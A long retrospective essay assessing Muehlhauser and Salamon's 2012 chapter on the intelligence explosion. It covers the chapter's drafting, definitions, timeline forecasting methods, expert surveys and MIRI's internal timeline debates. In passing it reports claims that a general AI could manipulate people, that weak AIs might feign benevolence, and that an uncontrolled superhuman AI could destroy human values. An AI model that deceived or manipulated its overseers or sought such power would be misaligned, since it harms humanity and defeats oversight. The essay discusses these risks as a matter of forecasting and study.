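# Muehlhauser and Salamon's "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012) in hindsight

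## What did the 2012 chapter claim?

*Intelligence Explosion* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, is a short survey of arguments about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). It examines whether people will build machines as intelligent as themselves this century, whether far more intelligent machines would soon follow, and what that would mean for humanity. It takes up pages 15 to 40 of *Singularity Hypotheses*, a book edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, with twenty chapters for and against the "technological singularity". The term loosely refers to a break in human history that superhuman machines or radically enhanced humans would bring about. The book's copyright date is 2012, but Springer released the hardcover on 13 April 2013, according to the publisher's page. Most chapters carry a brief critical reply, and the economist Robin Hanson wrote the one to Muehlhauser and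 Salamon, according to co-editor Eric Steinhart's contents list for the book.

Muehlhauser and Salamon both worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Muehlhauser was its executive director from 2011 to 2015. The institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) after the Singularity Summit of 2012, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The book uses both names: the old one in the editors' overview and the new one on the chapter's first page. MIRI's *"Singularity Hypotheses" Published* (April 2013) described Salamon as a "previous MIRI researcher". In 2015 Muehlhauser moved to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, where he leads grantmaking on AI governance and international policy, according to its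 *Luke Muehlhauser* page.

The idea in the chapter's title comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In a 1965 passage reprinted in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought this "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, while Muehlhauser and Salamon gave it "a good chance".

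### From abstract to printed chapter

The project began in 2011 with *The Intelligence Explosion*, an extended abstract by Salamon and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Its full title was the same as the later chapter's. It already outlined the argument that human-level AI may come this century, may improve rapidly once it exists, and, without careful design, could rearrange the world so drastically that humans could no longer live in it.

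The printed chapter omits three of the abstract's boldest points. Salamon and Bostrom opened the abstract with past jumps in economic growth. By their figures, early humans needed about a million years to add enough output to keep another million people alive, farmers around 5000 BC needed two centuries, and the modern world economy needs ninety minutes. They also wrote that the range of scenarios without a fairly rapid "takeoff" (the passage from human-level to vastly superhuman AI) looked small, "although non-negligible". Finally, they warned that AIs with many different goals would mimic benevolence while still weak.

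In November 2011, Muehlhauser shared the work on LessWrong, a discussion site with many readers interested in the subject. Posting as lukeprog (2011), he explained in *Toward an overview analysis of intelligence explosion* that he and Salamon wanted one brief article they could hand to people. They had to summarize whole fields, from neuroscience to arms races, in a paragraph or a sentence each, and a single paragraph occasionally took several days. He therefore posted the text in pieces and asked for corrections, following the model of the Polymath Project, in which mathematicians solve problems together online.

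The text changed considerably during drafting. The first version of the introduction, lukeprog's *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft*, cited three scientists as proof that people can forecast usefully from little data. One was Svante Arrhenius, who estimated in 1896 how much doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet. A reader replied that Arrhenius had been lucky, because errors in the data happened to offset the simplifications in his model, and another objected to picking out successes from a mass of failed predictions. The authors dropped the passage, partly because they had no time to check it. In December, lukeprog's *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* (2011) still listed Salamon as first author.

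Muehlhauser shared the finished manuscript for comment during peer review, in his post *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, and replaced it with a preprint on 31 March 2012. The preprint differs slightly from the printed Springer version. Only the printed version has a long passage on two theoretical designs: AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an optimal learning agent, and the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Muehlhauser and Salamon call both "breakthroughs" and cite them as a reason to think that AI may arrive this century.

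### Three claims and their hedges

The abstract of the printed chapter contains three claims:

1. Before 2100, there is "a substantial chance" that people will create human-level AI.
2. If people do create it, there is "a good chance vastly superhuman AI will follow" by way of an intelligence explosion.
3. An explosion that nobody controls "could destroy everything we value", while a controlled one "would benefit humanity enormously if we can achieve it".

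Muehlhauser and Salamon did not say what probability they meant by "substantial". The closest they came was in the section on timing, where they thought it "misguided" to be 90% confident that AI will succeed in the coming century, and also wrong to be 90% confident that it will not, which leaves a range of roughly 10% to 90%. They added that their claim was "not scientific", because technological forecasting was not advanced enough, but that they believed it reasonable.

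The second claim is conditional, so a reader who wants the overall chance of an explosion this century has to combine it with the first. For example, if each chance were 50%, a figure the authors did not give, the overall chance would be at most 25%. It is easy to omit the condition when summarizing the argument. In their overview of the same book, Eden and colleagues wrote that Muehlhauser and Salamon argue that an intelligence explosion "is likely".

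The chapter also hedges its third claim inconsistently. The abstract uses "could destroy", but the section on AI goals suggests that human extinction is the "default outcome from advanced AI". That is a much stronger claim, and evidence for the weaker one may do little to support it.

### What the authors meant by intelligence and AI

Muehlhauser and Salamon started from a definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for whom intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They called this optimization power. Then they considered two agents with equal power, one of which needs far more computation and time to get the same results. The thriftier agent seems the more intelligent, so they followed Yudkowsky, their colleague at the institute, and divided by cost:

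intelligence = optimization power ÷ resources used

The formula has the odd consequence that a machine that achieves ten times as much on ten times the hardware is exactly as intelligent as before. Muehlhauser and Salamon accepted this in a footnote, saying that more computing power increases a machine's optimization power but not its intelligence. Readers of the 2012 draft saw the problem, and one noted that bacteria might come out as smarter than humans because they accomplish far less but also use far fewer resources. That reader proposed holding an agent's available actions fixed and comparing what it achieves with them, so that an agent would be rated more intelligent for having a bigger brain but not for having more money. In the published chapter, the authors called their definition "a useful starting point" that later work could improve.

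Muehlhauser and Salamon used "AI" to mean general AI, systems that match or exceed human intelligence "in virtually all domains of interest". Anything less was narrow AI. Their example was Watson, the IBM computer that had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. They wrote that Watson would be helpless if dropped in a pond or asked to do original science, even with a month's warning. A general AI could invent technologies, use social skills to manipulate people, and learn its way around unfamiliar surroundings. The definition is demanding because "virtually all domains" includes physical and social tasks as well as desk work, so a system could do most scientific research and still not meet it.

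Muehlhauser and Salamon distinguished two routes to such a machine. Whole brain emulation means copying the structure of a brain into a computer in enough detail to reproduce its thinking. The engineers would not need to understand how intelligence works, because they would be copying software that evolution had already produced. De novo AI means inventing that software from scratch, through any of several research programs. One of these is connectionism, which uses artificial neural networks and includes today's large language models. The December draft had also divided AI that is not an emulation into transparent kinds, which their programmers understand, and opaque kinds, which they do not. A commenter, gwern, observed that emulations look like a subset of the opaque kind, and the printed chapter keeps only the division between emulation and de novo AI.

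### What they declined to assume

Muehlhauser and Salamon listed many disclaimers before making their argument. They did not assume that Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip) would continue, that hardware determines the pace of software, that faster computers mean faster thought, that technological trends are exponential, or that AI progress would speed up. Nor did they require intelligent machines to be conscious, to have human-like "intentionality", or to run on a conventional computer architecture. They pointed out that chess programs already pursue goals effectively without being conscious, so arguments against machine consciousness do not count against AI.

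They also refused to tell detailed stories about the future, because each added step makes a story less likely to come true. For example, a story with ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, has only a 35% chance of coming true as a whole. An outcome that can come about by several routes is more likely than any one of those routes. If five independent routes each have a 20% chance, there is a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. Muehlhauser and Salamon placed the intelligence explosion in this second class, with the evolution of eyes and the emergence of markets. The figures here are only illustrative, and the routes to AI may not be independent, since a war or a worldwide ban could close them all at once. The chapter lists societal collapse and deliberate prevention among the things that might delay AI.

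Finally, they left aside how fast or how local a takeoff would be, and whether it would end with one dominant system or a balance among many. But they defined an intelligence explosion as a chain of events that leads from human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI "fairly rapidly", so their claim does involve some speed. They never said whether "fairly rapidly" means days or decades.

This caution makes the chapter hard to refute. Neither the end of Moore's law nor a slowdown in AI research would count against it, and even reaching 2100 without human-level AI would be compatible with there having been a "substantial chance" of it. The chapter is also hard to score. The Brier score, a common measure for forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. If human-level AI arrives before 2100, a forecaster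 who said 10% scores 0.81 and one who said 90% scores 0.01. The chapter's wording is compatible with almost any probability between those two. One reader of the 2012 draft asked for a probability distribution over dates, but Muehlhauser and Salamon did not supply one.

Eden and the other editors had wanted firmer claims. They asked contributors to help turn the singularity hypothesis into "a coherent and falsifiable conjecture", and to say how evidence could refute or corroborate it. The LessWrong commenter XiXiDu went too far in complaining in 2011 that the institute's concepts were too vague to update on new evidence and that it could hold its position for another thousand years. The first claim has a date in it, and the second would look doubtful if human-level AI existed for decades and never moved far beyond people, but neither test was available in 2012. Supporting material, such as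 the statements about hardware, data and algorithms and the predictions of how goal-directed machines behave, can be checked sooner.

### The recommendation and its reception

The practical advice builds on Bostrom's 2002 idea of differential technological development, which is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. Muehlhauser and Salamon thought this too narrow, because a good outcome also seemed to depend on unsolved problems in decision theory and value theory, which are not technologies. They therefore recommended *differential intellectual progress*, which puts risk-reducing intellectual work of every kind ahead of risk-increasing work. For AI, this means solving the scientific, philosophical and technical problems of safety faster than capabilities grow, so that the first superhuman AI is safe, since "we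 may not get a second chance".

Muehlhauser and Salamon said little about who would carry out their advice. They also predicted that governments and companies would race to build AI first once it looked feasible, which would make that advice harder to follow. A reader of the draft argued that a country or group that gives up risky research alone lets others take the lead, while a worldwide agreement might come too late. The same reader hoped that buyers, except perhaps the military, would avoid unsafe machines anyway.

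Other early readers on LessWrong praised the draft for its clarity. One who had never read an article about AI found the section on safe goals "compelling/scary" but thought the opening disclaimers made the authors sound defensive. This reader also could not see how a "significant probability" of AI this century followed from the preceding evidence. LessWrong's reference entry, *Intelligence explosion*, later cited the chapter alongside a well-known 2010 analysis by the philosopher David Chalmers.

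In 2013 Yudkowsky, a colleague whose definition of intelligence Muehlhauser and Salamon had adopted, recommended the chapter "for a compact overview" to readers who were waiting for Bostrom's book on the subject. He sent readers to it for answers to the view that an intelligence explosion is impossible in principle. He treated as open the question of whether an AI that uses its gains to improve itself further would keep gaining enough to sustain the process. He counted the timing of an explosion among the things that people would like to know and probably cannot.

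## How well has its evidence on timing held up?

Muehlhauser and Salamon thought there was a "significant probability" of human-level AI this century but did not trust any single way of predicting the date. They considered expert opinion, hardware trends, the time since the 1956 Dartmouth conference that founded the field, progress so far, evolution, and research effort, and saw problems with each.

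Hardware trends are the easiest of these to extrapolate. In 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge used them to predict greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, but he conceded in a 2003 reprint that fast enough computers might arrive before anyone knew how to program them. Muehlhauser and Salamon accepted that objection. The objection has mattered less than they supposed, because today's leading systems are neural networks that improve fairly steadily as developers train them with more computation and data. Hardware trends were a better guide to the next decade than the chapter suggested, though they still did not show when human-level AI would arrive.

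The argument from evolution is that a process with no understanding produced human intelligence, so creating intelligence cannot be impossibly hard for engineers. But people can only ask the question on a planet where evolution succeeded, so its success here is weak evidence that the task is easy. Modern neural networks lend the argument some support, since they gain skills through training that nobody programmed by hand.

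Muehlhauser and Salamon illustrated the effect of research effort with a man digging a ten-kilometer ditch at 100 meters a day. An observer would expect the job to take 100 days, but if twenty equally fast diggers join him on the second day, they finish the rest in under five. Progress per year is a poor guide to how long research will take when the number of researchers and the quality of their tools are changing, and both changed a great deal after 2012.

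### The coin-toss model

The chapter models AI's arrival as a weighted coin tossed once a year until it lands on "AI", with the weighting unknown. In the 56 years from the Dartmouth conference to 2012, there were 56 tosses without success. If the yearly chance of success were 10%, the probability of waiting that long would be 0.9⁵⁶, or 0.3%. If it were 1%, the probability would be 0.99⁵⁶, or 57%. The wait is therefore strong evidence against a yearly chance of 10%, but very weak evidence against 1%. It also does little to distinguish between lower chances. If the yearly chance were one in 200, there would be a 76% probability of no success in 56 years, and if it were one in two million, there would almost certainly be none.

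Muehlhauser and Salamon did not turn this into a forecast. Doing so requires a prior, meaning a judgment of how plausible each weighting was before the first toss. Laplace's rule of succession uses a uniform prior, which treats every weighting from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After *n* years without AI, the chance of another *m* years without it is then

(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

For the 88 years from 2012 to 2100, this is 57 ÷ 145, or 39%, which leaves a 61% chance of AI by 2100.

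Most of this apparently strong support for the chapter comes from the prior. A uniform prior implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of AI within a year. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy made this objection in his *Report on Semi-informative Priors* (2021), and replaced the uniform prior with one that starts from a much lower chance in the first year. If that first-year chance was 1 in 100, the same 56 years without AI imply a 36% chance of AI by 2100. The chance by 2100 falls to 20% if the first-year chance was 1 in 300, and to 8% if it was 1 in 1,000.

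Davidson chose his starting values by looking at how often other ambitious research projects succeed, and favored something near 1 in 300. He counted research effort and computation as "tosses", as well as calendar years, so more effort or computation in a year raises the chance of success that year. His milestone was a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He estimated the chance of reaching it at about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, and offered these figures as a starting point for someone who ignores all other evidence about AI.

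The calendar version of the model treats a year in which AI proves famous conjectures the same as a year without progress. On the uniform prior, fourteen more years without human-level AI lower the chance of seeing it by 2100 from 61% to 51%, regardless of how much progress AI makes in that time. Ignoring evidence of progress becomes harder to justify as it accumulates.

### What the experts expected

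Muehlhauser and Salamon gave expert opinion little weight because experts often forecast no better than laypeople. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, seemed to confirm this for AI. They used a database, compiled by two Singularity Institute researchers, of 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI, and Armstrong reduced each of those to a single year. Of the 62 dated predictions they counted as expert, 34% placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 39% of the 33 others. They concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. They rejected the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

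The comparison with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The "expert" group apparently came from a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, among others, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed the error and noted that Grace could find it because the data were public.

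Grace's project, AI Impacts, had meanwhile cleaned up the database by removing duplicates, survey averages and entries that were not about general AI. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* has 65 predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for researchers who work directly on general AI and 2051 for other AI researchers. This gap need not reflect a difference in knowledge, since people who expect general AI soon are more likely to work on it. AI Impacts also found that dates in surveys were roughly a decade later than those in public statements by similar people, perhaps because people with surprising views are keener to publish them.

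It is also not quite true that researchers have always expected AI soon. The six predictions in the database from before 1980 gave unusually early dates. But in a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that Donald Michie published in 1973, the most popular answer was that AI was more than fifty years away.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) includes Michie's figures and reports the best-known survey from the chapter's time. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median estimates were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Only 170 of 549 people replied, and *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objected that the largest group, 72 people,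 came from a conference on general AI, while just 29 were leading experts. The objection is fair, but the 29 experts' median date for a 50% chance was 2050, only ten years later than the full sample's.

Two later surveys asked about different milestones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a panel surveyed in April and May 2026.

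| Survey | Milestone | Median date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Machines do most professions at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | Machines together do almost all economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks and at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

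The 2026 date is conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. The milestone excludes physical work, so the chapter's standard of "virtually all domains" is harder to meet in that respect.

These long-range dates have shifted without a clear trend, but recent short-range forecasts have often been too slow. In November 2025 the same institute's panel gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). A year later, AI solved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Armstrong and Sotala had used it in 2012 as an example of a problem whose solution date nobody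 could predict, because solving it depended on insight and not on steady work.

### Accelerators and speed bumps

The chapter also listed factors that might speed up or delay AI. More hardware and better algorithms have sped it up the most. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Chips improved far more slowly, with performance per dollar doubling roughly every two and a half years, so most of the growth came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer. Muehlhauser and Salamon were right that hardware would keep contributing even if Moore's law faltered, but the main reason was higher spending.

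Muehlhauser and Salamon compared two chess programs to show that algorithms had improved. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used about 1.5 trillion instructions per second. Deep Junior drew with Kasparov in 2003 using 0.015 trillion, so by this measure chess programs had become 100 times more efficient in six years. The size of the gain is plausible, since Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and Deep Junior about 3 million. But the comparison doesn't measure the gain precisely, because a draw is a weaker result than a win, each match lasted only six games, and Deep Blue ran on purpose-built chess chips whose work is hard to convert into ordinary instructions.

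A hundredfold gain in six years means halving the computation required about every eleven months. Epoch AI's Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation required for language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen, so the chapter's rate was not too high. However, algorithms and hardware are less separate than the chapter's list implies, because some of the best algorithms have an advantage only when developers train very large models.

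Massive datasets were another good choice. Muehlhauser and Salamon cited translation and speech recognition, and language models trained on much of the public internet have since taken the idea much further. Epoch AI warned in 2024 that developers might exhaust the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Developers have responded in part with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and learns from its successes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reported that several measures of ability began rising faster around 2024, when companies released "reasoning" models trained in this way, but cautioned that the speedup may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

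Neuroscience has contributed less than Muehlhauser and Salamon expected. Neural networks originally borrowed from it, but most of the gains since 2012 have come from engineering and scale. Science has accelerated, and the most important new research tool has been AI itself. Muehlhauser and Salamon had in mind more researchers in China and India, drugs that improve thinking, brain-computer interfaces and online collaboration.

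The two incentives on the list have been powerful, and the race that Muehlhauser and Salamon predicted has begun. Companies have invested enormous sums in the hope of automating work, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, partly to keep its lead.

The speed bumps have had less effect. Moore's law has weakened, but increased spending has compensated. Discoveries have become harder in at least one relevant field. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. AI has kept advancing because research effort has grown even faster than the difficulty, but that growth cannot continue forever. Society has not collapsed. Some people have voiced disinclination, but it has had little effect. In March 2023, thousands signed an open letter asking for a six-month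 pause in training the most powerful systems, and the leading companies carried on. Any of these speed bumps could still slow progress before 2100.

### Brain emulation

Muehlhauser and Salamon thought whole brain emulation was more predictable than other kinds of AI, because it seemed to need mainly better microscopes, computers and simulations. One of their 2011 drafts suggested that it might succeed "by 2070 if not 2030". Armstrong and Sotala agreed that emulation was one of the few routes that might plausibly need only steady work. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 46% of the general-AI group chose emulation, but none of the most-cited AI authors did.

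The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli and colleagues, reviews the field's progress since Anders Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. Scientists had mapped the connections of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. An emulation also has to reproduce how the neurons behave, which takes more than a map. Researchers mapped the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986 but still could not reproduce the whole animal's behavior from the map.

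So emulation, the more predictable route, is far behind. That does not refute the claim that it is more predictable, since emulation has advanced gradually while language models surprised almost everyone. But the claim gave little help with the chapter's main question of when AI would arrive by any route.

### How near is AI to the chapter's definition?

Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted a measure of progress that rises steadily enough to extrapolate and has a level at which one could expect AI. The best candidate today is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed it mainly for software tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The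 longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

Even people close to the measurements have struggled to predict them. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after a new model reached about 12 hours, that already seemed much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). November's figure is close to the original prediction, though METR had changed the tasks by then.

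The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, so increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

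A larger problem is that success on such tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. METR's own update included tasks that require judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The time horizon thus meets the first half of Muehlhauser and Salamon's wish, but nobody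 knows what horizon, if any, would amount to human-level AI.

The change since 2012 is plainer in mathematics. Watson, the chapter's example of narrow AI, could not do original science. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers. A short sequence of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the determinant. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explained that the proofs rule this out for the permanent, because the number of steps has to grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. 张 (2026) reported in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into a form that a computer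 can check. The same article quotes Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher, who thought the result went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques.

The contrast with Watson therefore no longer holds for original research, at least in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The other half of the example still holds, since a language model dropped in a pond would do no better than Watson. Human-level AI in the chapter's sense had not arrived by December 2026, and AI systems mainly lacked physical skill, judgment and reliability in ordinary jobs.

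### What the claim can be credited with

The chapter's "significant probability" was too vague to earn much credit as a forecast, and it was not bold for its time. The median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2075, which is more confidence than the chapter allowed. But at a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop, 41% of respondents said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The chapter's forecast did conflict with that view, and progress since 2012 has favored the forecast.

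A 2011 draft of the paper called it misguided to be 90% confident that AI would succeed in the coming *decade*. That was sound advice, since AI had not succeeded by 2021. The published version extends the warning to the whole century, which is now more questionable because the median expert in 2026 already gives an 80% probability to a milestone that excludes physical work. The warning against being 90% confident that AI will *not* arrive by 2100 appears in both versions and has held up better.

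## How did MIRI's and Muehlhauser's views on timelines change?

Muehlhauser and Salamon's range of roughly 10% to 90% left room for large disagreements, including one at their own institute. In a 2013 draft of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky put his median date for an intelligence explosion, the date by which he thought it was as likely as not to have happened, near 2035. Carl Shulman, a research fellow at the institute, put his near 2080. Yudkowsky wrote that neither could time it to the decade, but that a gap of 45 years was too large to ignore. When a reader asked how he had calculated 2035, he considered deleting the dates and called trying to time the explosion "a huge distraction".

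### Yudkowsky and Shulman in 2013

The disagreement had surfaced that January in the comments on ahartell's *Update on Kim Suozzi (cancer patient in want of cryonics)* (2013), a post about a young cancer patient whose brain had just been frozen in the hope of later revival. One commenter mentioned Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity. Shulman objected, and when another reader asked for his own date, he put his median "near the end of the century" for AI that can do almost anything a human can, assuming no catastrophe stopped progress. He called the estimate unstable and said he would defer a good deal to forecasters with strong track records. Yudkowsky later asked him in person for a year, and Shulman averaged his last several estimates to get 2083.

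Yudkowsky was astonished. He wrote that if he believed that, he would feel enormous relief, put almost all current time and money into launching the Center for Applied Rationality (a sister organization that teaches reasoning skills), and write more about biological catastrophes and global warming. Another reader alluded to a theorem of Robert Aumann's, which implies that ideal reasoners with the same starting assumptions cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. The reader had assumed that the institute's researchers settled the question long ago. Shulman replied that they had discussed it the year before.

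Shulman's main reason was that progress had been slow and was likely to get slower. AI had taken about sixty years to get where it was, even though computers kept getting cheaper, and the parts of a chip would shrink to the size of atoms within a decade or two. Big innovations in games, speech, vision and navigation were not coming much faster than before. If those trends continued, machines would take decades to match people at many tasks far easier than general intelligence. He also didn't expect smarter researchers to help soon. Even if genetic engineering for intelligence were ready in ten to twenty years and widespread ten years after that, the children would need another twenty to reach their productive prime.

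Yudkowsky reasoned that if AI had still not arrived by 2120, chips must have almost stopped improving by the early 2030s and academic AI must have stagnated. The machine learning methods that stock traders were advancing must have hit a limit, stayed secret or failed to generalize. Protein folding must have remained unsolved, and Anders Sandberg must have been wrong about nearly everything to do with brain emulation. Yudkowsky found all this too much to believe. Shulman answered that a slowdown in chips was quite plausible, and that Sandberg's own simulation of arrival dates for emulation centered on about 2075.

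Shulman was right that the old way of improving chips would falter and that human enhancement would be slow. But he expected weaker hardware progress to hold AI back, and developers made up the difference by spending more. His extrapolation from games, speech and vision failed within a few years. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and by then neural networks matched people on standard tests of image recognition. Yudkowsky was right that machine learning would generalize. Protein folding was also solved, but by AI (DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, in 2020), and the nanotechnology he associated with it has not followed. His confidence in emulation looks misplaced. Neither man mentioned a surge of investment in AI, which mattered more than most of what they did discuss.

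Both medians are still in the future. The 2026 expert panel's date of 2050 falls between them, closer to Yudkowsky's, but the panel's milestone excludes physical work.

### Muehlhauser's date

Muehlhauser's own estimate fell between his colleagues'. In a LessWrong comment in the summer of 2013, he gave a median of about 2065, assuming science did not come to a general halt. That median implies a probability above 50% before 2100, which gives some idea of what he might have meant by a "substantial chance" by then.

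The figure startled a prospective donor, who expected human-level AI around 2025 and asked what MIRI would do differently if it agreed. Muehlhauser said that if MIRI had believed this a year and a half earlier, it would have dropped long-term investments, including its forecasting research. It would have made the case to every rich person it knew, hired the best mathematicians it could and done almost nothing but technical work on Friendly AI, the chapter's term for AI with stable goals that preserve what humans value. The donor based that date on OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI, which Muehlhauser rightly thought unpromising.

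In the same exchange he wrote that no published progress in AI had ever changed his timelines. He had changed them only after learning how badly elites had handled the 2008 financial crisis, which made him expect less economic growth and therefore later AI. By then the deep learning boom had begun. A neural network called AlexNet had won the main image recognition contest by a wide margin the previous autumn.

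Muehlhauser had set out his general view in May 2013, in MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* He wrote it during a period of press interest in which Kevin Drum of *Mother Jones* predicted AI as smart as humans by 2040. Muehlhauser concluded that nobody could be confident that AI would come within 30 years, or that it would take more than 100. He also listed events that could upset any forecast, including the end of Moore's law, societal collapse and "a tipping point in development incentives".

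### The 2015 study

After moving to Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser asked a more exact question about timelines. *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser 2015) turned Müller and Bostrom's idea of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) into a test. An HLMI must do 95% of the occupations on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' list at least as well as the median person paid to do each one. It can have up to six months' training and cost up to 10,000 times as much as the worker.

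He was confident that no such machine would exist within ten years. The study is dated 12 October 2015, so the prediction came due in October 2025. It was correct, and no such machine existed by December 2026 either. The bureau lists more than 800 occupations, so a machine could fail at about 40 of them and still pass. But construction, repair and factory work account for well over 100, and no machine could do most of those jobs as well as a paid worker. Cost was not the obstacle, because the test allows a machine to cost $300,000 an hour if it does the work of a person paid $30 an hour.

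It was also a fairly easy prediction, and he may have been less sure of it than he sounded. His 70% confidence interval for the time until HLMI was "something like 10–120 years", or 2025 to 2135. If he split the remaining 30% equally between earlier and later dates, he gave HLMI a 15% chance of arriving within ten years. That forecast would earn a Brier score of about 0.02, which is very good, though anyone who had ruled HLMI out would have scored better. The interval easily contains his earlier median of 2065, so there is no sign that his central estimate had moved much.

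Muehlhauser put very little weight on the usual way of forecasting from hardware, which is to estimate how much computation a brain does and find the year when that much becomes affordable. Estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude. One method, associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec, implied that a brain's worth of computing already cost about $3 an hour, while others gave dates as late as 2087. Good algorithms can also make up for weak hardware, and most of the AI scientists he had talked to expected software to be the bottleneck.

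These are good objections to comparing computers with brains. But they led him to discount hardware almost entirely, and growth in the computation used for training later became one of the best guides to what AI could do. He also saw no clear way to extrapolate improvements in algorithms, though Epoch AI later found one.

Muehlhauser wrote that by the time a machine reaches human level in the last few occupations, it will probably be vastly superhuman in many of the others. That observation has aged well too, since AI systems now prove famous conjectures but cannot do a plumber's job. A forecast of "human-level AI" is therefore little help in predicting when AI will begin to matter.

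He also looked back at his May 2013 list of possible disruptions and thought that one of them, a tipping point in incentives, might have been happening "precisely as I was writing about it". He cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had pointed out that several applications of AI had recently become good enough to make money. Once that happens, even small improvements are worth large sums and attract more investment. Russell thought that industry had probably invested more in five years than governments had since the field began. Muehlhauser and Salamon had listed incentives as an accelerator in 2012, but this did not help Muehlhauser notice the change when it happened.

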